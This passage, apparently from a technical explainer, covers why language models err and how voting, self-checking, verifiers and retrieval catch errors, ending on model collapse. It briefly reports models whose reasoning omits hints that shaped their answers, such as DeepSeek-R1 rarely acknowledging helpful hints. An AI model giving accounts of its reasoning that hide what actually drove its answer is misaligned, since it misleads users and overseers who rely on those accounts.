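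Correcting a step can also leave the answer unchanged. In the arithmetic task, a skip-step model gives the same answer even after someone corrects a wrong number it has written. If the user's remark had already led the model to settle on Durham, replacing "Joan Pettifer" with "Margaret Oakes" in the chain might not change that answer. A grader of reasoning steps may therefore find the false sentence without finding the cause of the wrong answer. A false step that doesn't affect the answer is still a hallucination, and a reader may believe it.

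A right answer can also follow wrong steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong classify this combination separately, and it became common in their models once training errors pushed the models towards skipping the step. It can also occur when two mistakes cancel out, or when an invalid inference, like the one from Oakes's birthplace to her university, happens to reach a true conclusion. On a multiple-choice test, a model whose wrong result is not among the options, as happened to the assistant with the Huhulians, has to pick an option anyway and will sometimes pick the right one.

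Hints can also lead a model to the right answer. Young, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader who checks the reasoning only after a wrong answer would rarely come across these omissions, and neither would a developer who selects training examples by their final answers. The reasoning chains selected this way can include unused steps and false ones.

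## When does taking a vote among several answers remove errors?

A model that goes wrong in one attempt at a question may get it right in the next, because each attempt samples different tokens. *Self-consistency* uses this variation to raise accuracy without further training. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write a chain of thought.
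2. Sample several chains for the same question, instead of one chain built from the likeliest token at each point.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the final answer that appears most often.

Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems, by 17.9 percentage points, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. To count the votes, a program only has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. Neither the program nor a model has to check whether an answer is right.

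### The most probable answer wins

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. A majority of five independent samples is right if at least three of them are:

P = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With 25 samples the majority is right 85% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32%, 15% and 2% of the time for the same three sample sizes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) traces the two conditions for a successful majority vote back to Condorcet: each voter must do better than chance, and the voters' errors must not be highly correlated.

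When there are many possible answers, the right one can win a vote with less than half of the probability if it is more likely than each wrong answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong answers have 10% each. The right answer then wins a vote among 100 samples more than 99% of the time. But if one wrong answer has 45% and the other wrong answers are rare, the right answer wins only about 4% of such votes, while a single sample is right 30% of the time.

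Voting finds the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true. The model asked about *The Ferry at Low Water* answers Durham 38% of the time and Leeds 33% of the time. A vote among a thousand samples would return Leeds only about 3% of the time. The same problem arises when developers train a model by rewarding it for matching its own majority answer.

### Errors that samples share

Repeated samples from one model are independent only in the sense that no sample affects another. They all come from the same probabilities, which give the correct answer a lower chance on some questions than on others. The table shows three invented models that each get 60% of single attempts right on questions with two possible answers.

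| Accuracy on individual questions | One sample | Vote of five | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% on half, 30% on half | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Always right on 60%, always wrong on 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

We therefore can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether voting will help. With enough samples, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct.

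Correlation puts a number on this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right votes among n voters with accuracy p and average correlation ρ:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Without correlation the variance shrinks towards zero as voters join. With correlation it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) turns the formula into an effective number of independent voters:

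n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. It measures how steady the vote share is, not how accurate the result is. *Odds Law* also proves that if shared influences never push the voters' accuracy below one half, the majority still converges on the truth, only more slowly. If some questions mislead most of the voters, adding more voters cannot bring the error rate below a certain level, as in the second row of the table. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It suggests that a simple majority may not be the right threshold when, for instance, accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one.

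### Do different models make different mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to poll several models instead of one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety this provides by counting how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. It was 42% for 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options and random choice would give about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after controlling for company and architecture.

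Part of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Some of it probably comes from tempting wrong options. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If they had picked wrong options at random, the most popular wrong option on a typical question would have drawn about 23% of the models. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

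*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the effect among models that judge other models' output. Ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula above, no number of such judges would be equivalent to more than two independent ones. The best combination mixed these leading models with open-weight ones, so there is some useful variety among models.

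A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. On the questions they got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote can't identify which one. Shared errors could explain the loss, but so could giving every model an equal vote, which lets weaker models outvote the best one. A user who doesn't already have the answers may not know which model is best.

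### Slips and gaps in knowledge

A sum has one right answer and many wrong ones, so careless slips tend to produce different wrong answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) includes an example in which someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. A single attempt gave 48 + 24 = 62. Five attempts gave 72, 72, 62, 72 and 72, so the vote returned the correct total of 72.

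In another of Mehta's examples, a babysitter who charges $12 an hour works for 50 minutes. The single attempt gave the correct answer, $10. The five attempts gave $10, $12, $12, $12 and $10, so the vote replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Mehta attributes the mistake to rounding, but whatever the cause, it won the vote because it appeared in three of the five attempts.

Arbuzov and colleagues use this distinction to explain why voting helps with reasoning more than with recalling facts. Errors in reasoning vary between samples, while a gap in knowledge makes every sample fail in the same way. They have no measure that distinguishes the two kinds of error beforehand, and only observe afterwards that voting helped with one and not the other.

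Gaps in knowledge don't always produce the same wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 was guessing when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A vote can't help there, because the true date is no more probable than many others. A strong association, such as one with the better-known novelist Joan Pettifer, instead leads the samples toward the same wrong answer. Voting fails in both cases, but in the first, the disagreement among the answers shows that something is wrong.

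### Disagreement as a warning

Several methods use differences among sampled answers to detect hallucinations. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. It treats a sentence as suspect if the other answers contradict it or don't support it. The method doesn't need a reference text or access to the model's internals.

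*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures disagreement in meaning instead of wording. A second model groups the sampled answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other, so that "He was born on 3 July" and "His birthday is 3 July" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of probability in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

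If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If three equally weighted samples give three different dates, it is ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest value possible with three samples. Suppose ten samples about *The Ferry at Low Water* gave Durham four times, Leeds three times and three other cities once each. The entropy would be about 1.4, and a system could decline to answer instead of returning Durham. The consistency check that raised GPT-5's score under a penalty for errors uses the same principle but compares only two answers.

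A model's answers can have high entropy and still be right, as when it is asked to name any English river. Low entropy is more dangerous, because a model that wrongly says "Durham" ten times out of ten looks certain. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a *self-consistent error* and found that all four types of detection method it tested struggled with such errors. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent errors were as frequent or more so. As models grow, voting and checks for disagreement therefore both miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

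Its remedy adds evidence from a second model's internal states, which improved detection in three model families. It relies on the observation that self-consistent errors often differ between models. This is compatible with the findings of Kim and colleagues, since two models that give the same answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong still differ on the other 40%, and on many questions only one of them is wrong.

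### A vote at every step

In a long task, it matters where the votes take place. Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 99% and each step gets three independent votes. The majority is right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

This lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the cost.

Voting at every step works much better than using the same amount of computation to vote on the final answers of complete runs, because it can remove an error before the next step builds on it. A 200-step task succeeds 13% of the time without voting and 94% of the time with three votes at every step. With three complete runs and a vote on their final answers, it succeeds about 15% of the time, if wrong answers never coincide and the program picks at random when all three differ. The right answer gets a majority only if at least two runs are right throughout. In a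 1,000-step task, only about one run in 23,000 is free of errors, so a vote on final answers would need tens of thousands of runs for the right answer to appear even a few times.

These figures apply when every step is equally hard, the samples err independently and each step has an answer that the program can compare across samples. Ordinary written reasoning often doesn't meet the last condition, because two chains may divide the same problem into different steps.

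### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied voting at each step to a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the million-step work, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that single reasoning models failed completely beyond eight disks in earlier tests by researchers at Apple.

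Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move, as Pushkin and Abbé did with Checkers Jumping, and shows it no history beyond the previous move. The program keeps sampling until one response has k more votes than any other. If a single response is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong responses are identical, the step comes out right with probability

P(step) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

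Raising this probability to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing the task without an error. When p is 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. When p is 99%, a lead of three gives 34% and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of calls rises only a little faster than the length of the task. If each call handled several moves, the computation needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because votes would have to match on whole sequences of moves.

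The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, after comparing error rates and prices. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per step but was projected to cost more in total. With a required lead of three votes, the run needed at least 3.1 million responses, and the researchers estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. The model completed all the moves without an error.

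MAKER also discards responses that are too long or in the wrong format before counting votes. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. These long responses were too rare to change the average much, but they made it more likely that several votes on the same step would be wrong. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps, but without the filter this happened much more often.

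One step still needed 18 votes before the correct move won. In the wrong responses that the researchers reproduce, the model mistook the largest disk, at the bottom of a peg, for the top one. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, which the rules forbid. Some responses listed disk 13 at one end of the peg and some at the other, so the votes for this error were split between two candidates.

This method makes an error more likely at any step where a wrong response is more likely than the right one. If p is 40%, requiring a lead of three lowers the chance of getting that step right to 23%, so the whole run has at most a 23% chance of success. Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checkers Jumping, where most attempts contained the same copying error. The Hanoi task avoids much of this difficulty because a short description of the position contains everything the model needs, the strategy is in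 the prompt, and all moves are about equally hard. The researchers could also measure p in advance because they knew the correct move at every step.

Meyerson and colleagues say that the experiment tests whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can find one. In a preliminary test of finding plans, they had the model propose ways of dividing a multiplication into smaller problems and vote on those too. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication also has exact answers that a program can compare, whereas few plans for writing software or treating a patient would match word for word. A model would have to decide which plans were equivalent, and it could make errors in doing so.

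### Does voting make the reasoning more faithful?

A vote on final answers counts an answer the same whether the chain of reasoning produced it or merely accompanied it. In January 2026, Mehta tested whether faithfulness changes with the number of samples. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with one, five and 20 samples. For each sample, Mehta also asked the model for the answer without reasoning and counted the chain as faithful if the two answers differed.

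| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Chains counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 54%, 51%, 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 27%, 89%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 44%, 48%, 54% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 26%, 21%, 22% |

Mehta concludes that voting helps some models and harms others, but the only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's gain with five samples. Each chain is a separate sample from the same prompt, so producing five can't change how the model reasons in any one. The data therefore don't support Mehta's suggestion that Claude overthinks easy problems when it has to produce several chains. The share of faithful chains should stay about the same however many there are, so a jump from 27% to 89% points to a fault in the measurement. For example, an unreadable reply to the question without reasoning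 would differ from the chain's answer and count as evidence of faithfulness. Claude's accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on 100 problems, which suggests that some results are missing.

The test also measures only whether a model needed its chain, and a model can use a chain that it doesn't need.

Voting may not remove an error caused by a misleading hint in the prompt, because all the samples are generated from that same prompt. If the user says, "I'm fairly sure it was Durham", and this makes Durham the most probable answer, taking more votes makes Durham more likely to win, even if none of the chains of reasoning that lead to it mention the user's remark.

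## Can a model find and correct its own mistakes?

Voting fails when most samples contain the same error, but a model might still notice that error if asked to reread its answer. To correct the Durham answer, the model would have to detect the error, locate it in the sentence "The author is Joan Pettifer", and repair it by naming someone else. Even if the model always detected and located the error, then ruled out Pettifer and drew again from its remaining probabilities, it would correctly name Margaret Oakes only 58% of the time (0.35/0.60) and some other novelist otherwise. If it detected only 70% of such errors and located 70% of those, it would name the right author 29% of the time.

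### The generation-verification gap

Detection is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measure, the *generation-verification gap*. A model f answers each question many times, a verifier g scores the answers, and a filter discards those with low scores. If J is average accuracy and f[g] stands for the answers that remain,

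gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

When f and g are the same model, the gap is the accuracy the model gains by using its own judgement to select among its outputs.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the model approves 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the approved answers are right and the gap is 24 points. If the model also approved 80% of the wrong answers, the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement (here 24/60, or 40%), because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

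They measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been through pretraining. On school mathematics, almost no method of checking answers helped the smallest models. In larger models, the relative gap grew with the computation spent on pretraining, at least when the model reasoned before giving a score. When scoring its own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave a 10 more often than any other score.

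### When checking is easier than solving

You can check a completed Sudoku by reading its rows, columns and boxes, but filling one in may take a long search. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this a computational gap in *The Future of Facts*. They describe solving as "provably harder" than checking for many problems, but for puzzles like Sudoku that claim rests on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP.

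The conjecture also concerns puzzles of growing size, and it does not establish what a given language model can do. Song and colleagues tested models on 4 × 4 Sudokus. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and selecting among its answers added 17 percentage points. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. A program can easily check a small grid, but checking still takes several steps of reasoning, which the small models could not carry out reliably.

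Facts are different because a model can't work them out by reasoning. A model that has not learned Adam Kalai's birthday can't check a guess at it either. The same 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and selection raised that by less than a third of a percentage point.

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless found a large gap between recognising facts and producing them. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise a right answer before they could produce it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged production more than recognition. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. It gave the right final score for basketball games from around 2013 50% of the time, but when the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Guessing helps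 far more with yes/no questions than with scores, so these figures overstate the difference. The model could still help settle a disagreement. If two people propose different scores and one of them is right, it would accept only the right score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong score 2.4% of the time, provided its two verdicts are independent.

The two studies are compatible because they used wrong answers from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers from outside the model, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge what it had just written. A model tends to give its own wrong answer a high probability, which makes that answer hard for it to reject. The model in the Oakes example could probably reject a claim that Agatha Christie wrote *The Ferry at Low Water*, but it assigns the highest probability to Pettifer as the author.

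Further training doesn't always repair this judgement. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and kept training models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still approved the old one.

### The self-correction blind spot

Early studies of self-correction reported gains of about 7% on the GSM8K word problems and 15% on a test of common sense. Huang and colleagues re-examined these results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), letting models revise their answers for up to two rounds without outside feedback on whether the first answer was right. The models could not reliably correct their reasoning under these conditions, and some revisions made the answers worse.

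A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the model appears to have just written that 1 + 1 is 3, and it can continue from there. In the other, the same sentence stands in the user's message. If A_own and A_user are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer,

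blind spot = 1 − A_own/A_user

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a reasoning mode. With a blind spot of that size, a model that overcame 80% of the errors in a user's message would overcome only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off went from 4.5% correct answers to 79.3%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot even without the added word, which Tsui attributes to their training examples. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words that mark a change of course, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two large collections of reasoning text contains between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of these reasoning examples reduced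 its blind spot by 76%.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model corrected some planted errors, including models without a reasoning mode. But success fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points (excluding DeepSeek-R1) when the errors were in the models' own reasoning.

The 64.5% figure also shouldn't be read as the share of real errors that models could fix if they tried. When Tsui moved errors that models had made themselves into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Every answer in the "Wait" experiment also contained an error, so changing an answer could hardly do harm, whereas in normal use many of the answers a model reconsiders are right.

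### Why repeated checking breaks right answers

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, measured that harm. Eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model then checked its own answer. If it flagged an error, it looked for the first faulty step, went back to the step before, and continued from there. It repeated this until it approved the answer or ran out of attempts.

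On average, a single check flagged 68.3% of wrong answers and approved 66.9% of right ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right.

| | 700 right answers | 300 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 468 | 95 |
| Model raises an alarm | 232 | 205 |

More than half of the alarms are false, even though the model judges about two thirds of all answers correctly. Because most answers are right, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more alarms than a high rate of true ones. Catching a wrong answer helps only if the model then corrects it, and most attempts failed. A false alarm is harmless if the model arrives at the right answer again. The models changed 10.9% of the answers that were right at first to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of those that were wrong. For the 1,000 answers above, that is about 76 made wrong and 19 corrected.

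Samanta and colleagues then sampled nine verdicts in each round and tried different rules for combining them. The last column shows how each rule would affect a model that starts with 70% of its answers right.

| Alarm if | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers approved | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check objects | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 64% |
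| Any of nine checks objects | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 57% |
| Most of nine object | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 63% |
| All nine object | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 67% |

A stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors, and none of these rules improves accuracy over leaving the answers unchanged. At the rates for a single check, correction would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of the answers were right at first.

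The damage was concentrated in two situations. When a model flagged a problem but then found no faulty step, the procedure made 51% of the initially correct answers wrong. When the model used all its attempts without approving anything, that figure was 77%. Samanta and colleagues added a rule that restores the original answer in both situations. With this rule, the models corrected more answers than they made wrong in nearly every round. The improved method outperformed two older ones on every model but the smallest.

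### Locating the faulty step

Models do much better when someone tells them which answers are wrong. With an answer key used to decide when to try again, the same procedure raised accuracy by 20% to 40% over ordinary chains of thought. Some of this gain comes simply from having more attempts. A model that is right 40% of the time reaches 87% if it can make up to four independent attempts, stopping when the key shows it has succeeded, even if it never locates an error. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether their method is real self-correction or well-organised retrying.

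Where the models restarted did matter, though. When they wrote their reasoning one complete step at a time, 60% to 80% of restarts began before the first error, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary chains of thought. Restarts from an error-free point reached the right answer two to four times as often as those that kept an error, as one would expect if a wrong sentence left in the context misleads the model's later reasoning. These percentages are approximate because three stronger models identified the first error, and all three chose the same step in only 51% of cases.

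Another approach is to find mistakes with a *process reward model*, which grades individual reasoning steps. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues published labels for about 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, and a lot of later work on step graders builds on them. A process reward model can also be used to choose among several chains of reasoning or to supply rewards during training.

Grading an agent's steps is harder. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by agents that searched the web, used a command line or served simulated customers. The experts gave a step +1 if it advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable exploration that led nowhere, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Pairs of experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, but three leading models that supplied reference labels matched the final human labels on only 67% to 72%. The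 20 models tested as graders were biased towards calling steps correct and often confused exploration with error. Their grades still helped pick the best of several runs when combined with a grade for the outcome.

Fan and colleagues also give −1 to every later step that depends on an uncorrected mistake, so their labels don't measure step accuracy in the sense used earlier. In the Durham chain, "Pettifer studied in Durham" would get −1, even though the model carried out that step correctly given the name it had written. The rule makes sense for finding when a run went wrong, but it would produce error rates too high for the horizon formula.

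A grader also has to object before the agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email.

### Hiding the first answer

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when they asked about each one separately. *Chain-of-verification*, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this ability. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft. The questions are most useful if the model answers them without seeing the draft, because it then has no false statement to stay consistent with. But the method only removes errors that the model doesn't repeat. If asked again who wrote *The Ferry at Low Water*, the model would still be more likely to name Pettifer than Oakes. Chain-of-verification was one of the two methods that Samanta and colleagues outperformed, but they used reasoning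 tests, which suit it less well than lists of facts do.

A fresh session hides even more, because the reviewer sees the finished text but none of the conversation that produced it. A model therefore sees its own mistakes as if someone else had made them. Tsui's results suggest that this should help a lot. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested the idea by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The last column is the F1 score, which combines the first two and is low if either is low.

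| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance. Song claimed a significant lead in the first version of the paper but withdrew the claim after finding that one run's records were unreliable. All four methods missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Some findings that matched none of these may have been real faults, since Claude wrote the originals and may have made other errors. The experiment supports starting a new session for a second review, but it gives little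 reason to expect a large benefit from the new session itself.

### Training models to check

Prompts rely on whatever checking ability a model already has. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train that ability directly. The reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models can have the same effect even when that isn't its goal. If the reward depends only on the final result, a chain that contains an error and its correction gets the same reward as one without errors, so the model learns that going back can increase its reward. This training requires a reliable reward, such as one based on an answer key, but the trained model can correct itself without one.

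*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) extends this to mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough because the argument must also be sound. Its developers trained a verifier to find faults in proofs. They added *meta-verification*, a check on whether the reported faults are real, which greatly reduced the number of invented faults. They then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems before it finishes. As the proofs became harder to check, the developers spent more computation on verification and used the results as new training labels, without human annotation. The model performs strongly in competition mathematics. Meta-verification addresses the false alarms that caused the models to fail in the Samanta experiment, but the checks are all done by language models, so a fault that they all miss will remain in the proof.

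### Which model should do the checking?

A model that already checks itself while it reasons may gain little from checking again. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

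For each pair of models, one as solver and one as verifier, they calculated a *verifier gain*:

gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

This measure is close to the generation-verification gap and estimates what a user would gain by sampling answers until the verifier approves one. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers by other models in their family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Stronger models did not gain more from self-checking. They approved a larger share of the wrong answers that they or related models had given than weaker models did. Checking helped more on mathematics and logic problems than on others.

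Differences in solver accuracy, rather than family, may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a verifier approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Keeping only the approved answers raises accuracy from 40% to 75% for a weaker solver, but only from 80% to about 95% for a stronger one, which has less room to improve. When a strong model checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker than it is, and Song and colleagues found that weaker models' errors are also easier to detect. Lu and colleagues did find that the gain falls as solver and verifier produce more similar answers, which supports their explanation. Showing how much a different family adds would require comparing equally accurate solvers. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models from different companies tend to share wrong answers, so other families are not fully independent.

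### Checks outside the model

Running a model's code against tests checks it without relying on the model's own assessment. The error messages can be returned to the model to show that something is wrong and often where. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so some wrong programs can pass. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If the model writes a correct program 40% of the time, 93% of the programs that pass are correct. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, that share falls to 17%. Sampling until something passes is therefore risky on problems far beyond the model's ability.

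Retrieval does the same job for facts. A library catalogue would settle who wrote *The Ferry at Low Water*, whatever probability the model gives to Joan Pettifer. But the model still has to find the right page, read it correctly and choose between sources that disagree. Davidson and colleagues point out that retrieval systems increasingly draw on text written by language models. A search might return the website where the user posted the Durham answer, which would seem to confirm the model's mistake.

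Proof assistants such as Lean offer the strictest check, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and established results. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended, but doesn't have to check the steps of the proof. If a proof is written only in ordinary prose, a person or another model has to judge every step, and either can miss an error.

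## What happens when a model is trained again and again on its own output?

Unit tests and proof assistants can keep some of a model's mistakes out of later training data. Without such checks, a new model trained on an old one's output inherits the old one's errors and omissions. In the simplest case, called *replacement*, developers train a first model on real data, have it generate a new dataset, and train a second model on that dataset alone. The second model generates the data for the third, and so on. Replacement isolates the effect of repeated copying, but commercial developers do not discard their real data this way, and keeping or adding real data changes the outcome a great deal.

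### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues, who described model collapse in a 2023 preprint and in *Nature* in 2024, trace it to three kinds of error:

1. Finite samples. A dataset of limited size never matches the frequencies of its source exactly, and it can miss rare items altogether.
2. Limited capacity. A model may be too simple for its data. A single bell curve can't reproduce data with two humps, however many samples it gets.
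3. Imperfect optimisation. Training may settle on the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and a large enough model, for example because of the training objective.

If limited capacity is the only source of error, the error arises in the first generation. The single curve misrepresents the two humps, but the next model can copy that curve perfectly. Finite samples, however, add a new error in every generation. A more flexible model does not necessarily help, because it can also fit the noise in its sample more closely.

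The learner's own biases can even be useful. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on well-structured data, though the prediction covers only a simplified kind of neural network.

### A shrinking bell curve

Suppose someone draws n numbers from a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Maximum likelihood, the principle behind pretraining, selects the curve under which these numbers are most probable. Its mean is the sample mean x̄, and its variance is

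s² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

This is slightly too small on average, because x̄ comes from the same numbers and lies closer to them than μ does. Measured from μ, the squared distances average σ². Measured from x̄, they are smaller by (x̄ − μ)², which itself averages σ²/n. So

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n)σ²

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

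Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which makes the expected variance exactly right. The theorem in *Nature* uses the corrected formula, and the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 because the errors multiply. An overestimate of 10% followed by an underestimate of 10% leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most runs, but it grows so large in a few that the average doesn't fall.

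| With 100 samples per generation | Dividing by n | Dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected variance after 100 generations | 37% | 100% |
| Median variance after 100 generations | 13% | 36% |
| Expected squared drift of the mean, in the long run | levels off at σ² | grows without limit |

The mean drifts because each generation estimates it with a new random error. The errors shrink as the curve narrows, so in almost every run the mean eventually settles, usually at the wrong value.

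The spread shrinks slowly when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that with n samples per generation it vanishes over roughly n generations, so a million samples per generation would delay this for roughly a million generations. Increasing the sample size with each generation can stop the decline. If generation t gets 100t² samples, the expected variance never falls more than about 1.6% below its starting value. More complicated models may need faster growth. For a simple diffusion model (a type of image generator), *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) derives error bounds that require the sample size to grow as the fourth power of the generation number. The tenth generation would then need 10,000 times as many samples as the first.

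The decline also depends on each model learning from the output of the one before it. In distillation, many student models can learn from one fixed teacher, and no student's errors reach the others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves, for a range of settings, that a model trained only on synthetic data need not collapse if the source of that data is stable.

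### A fact that drops out

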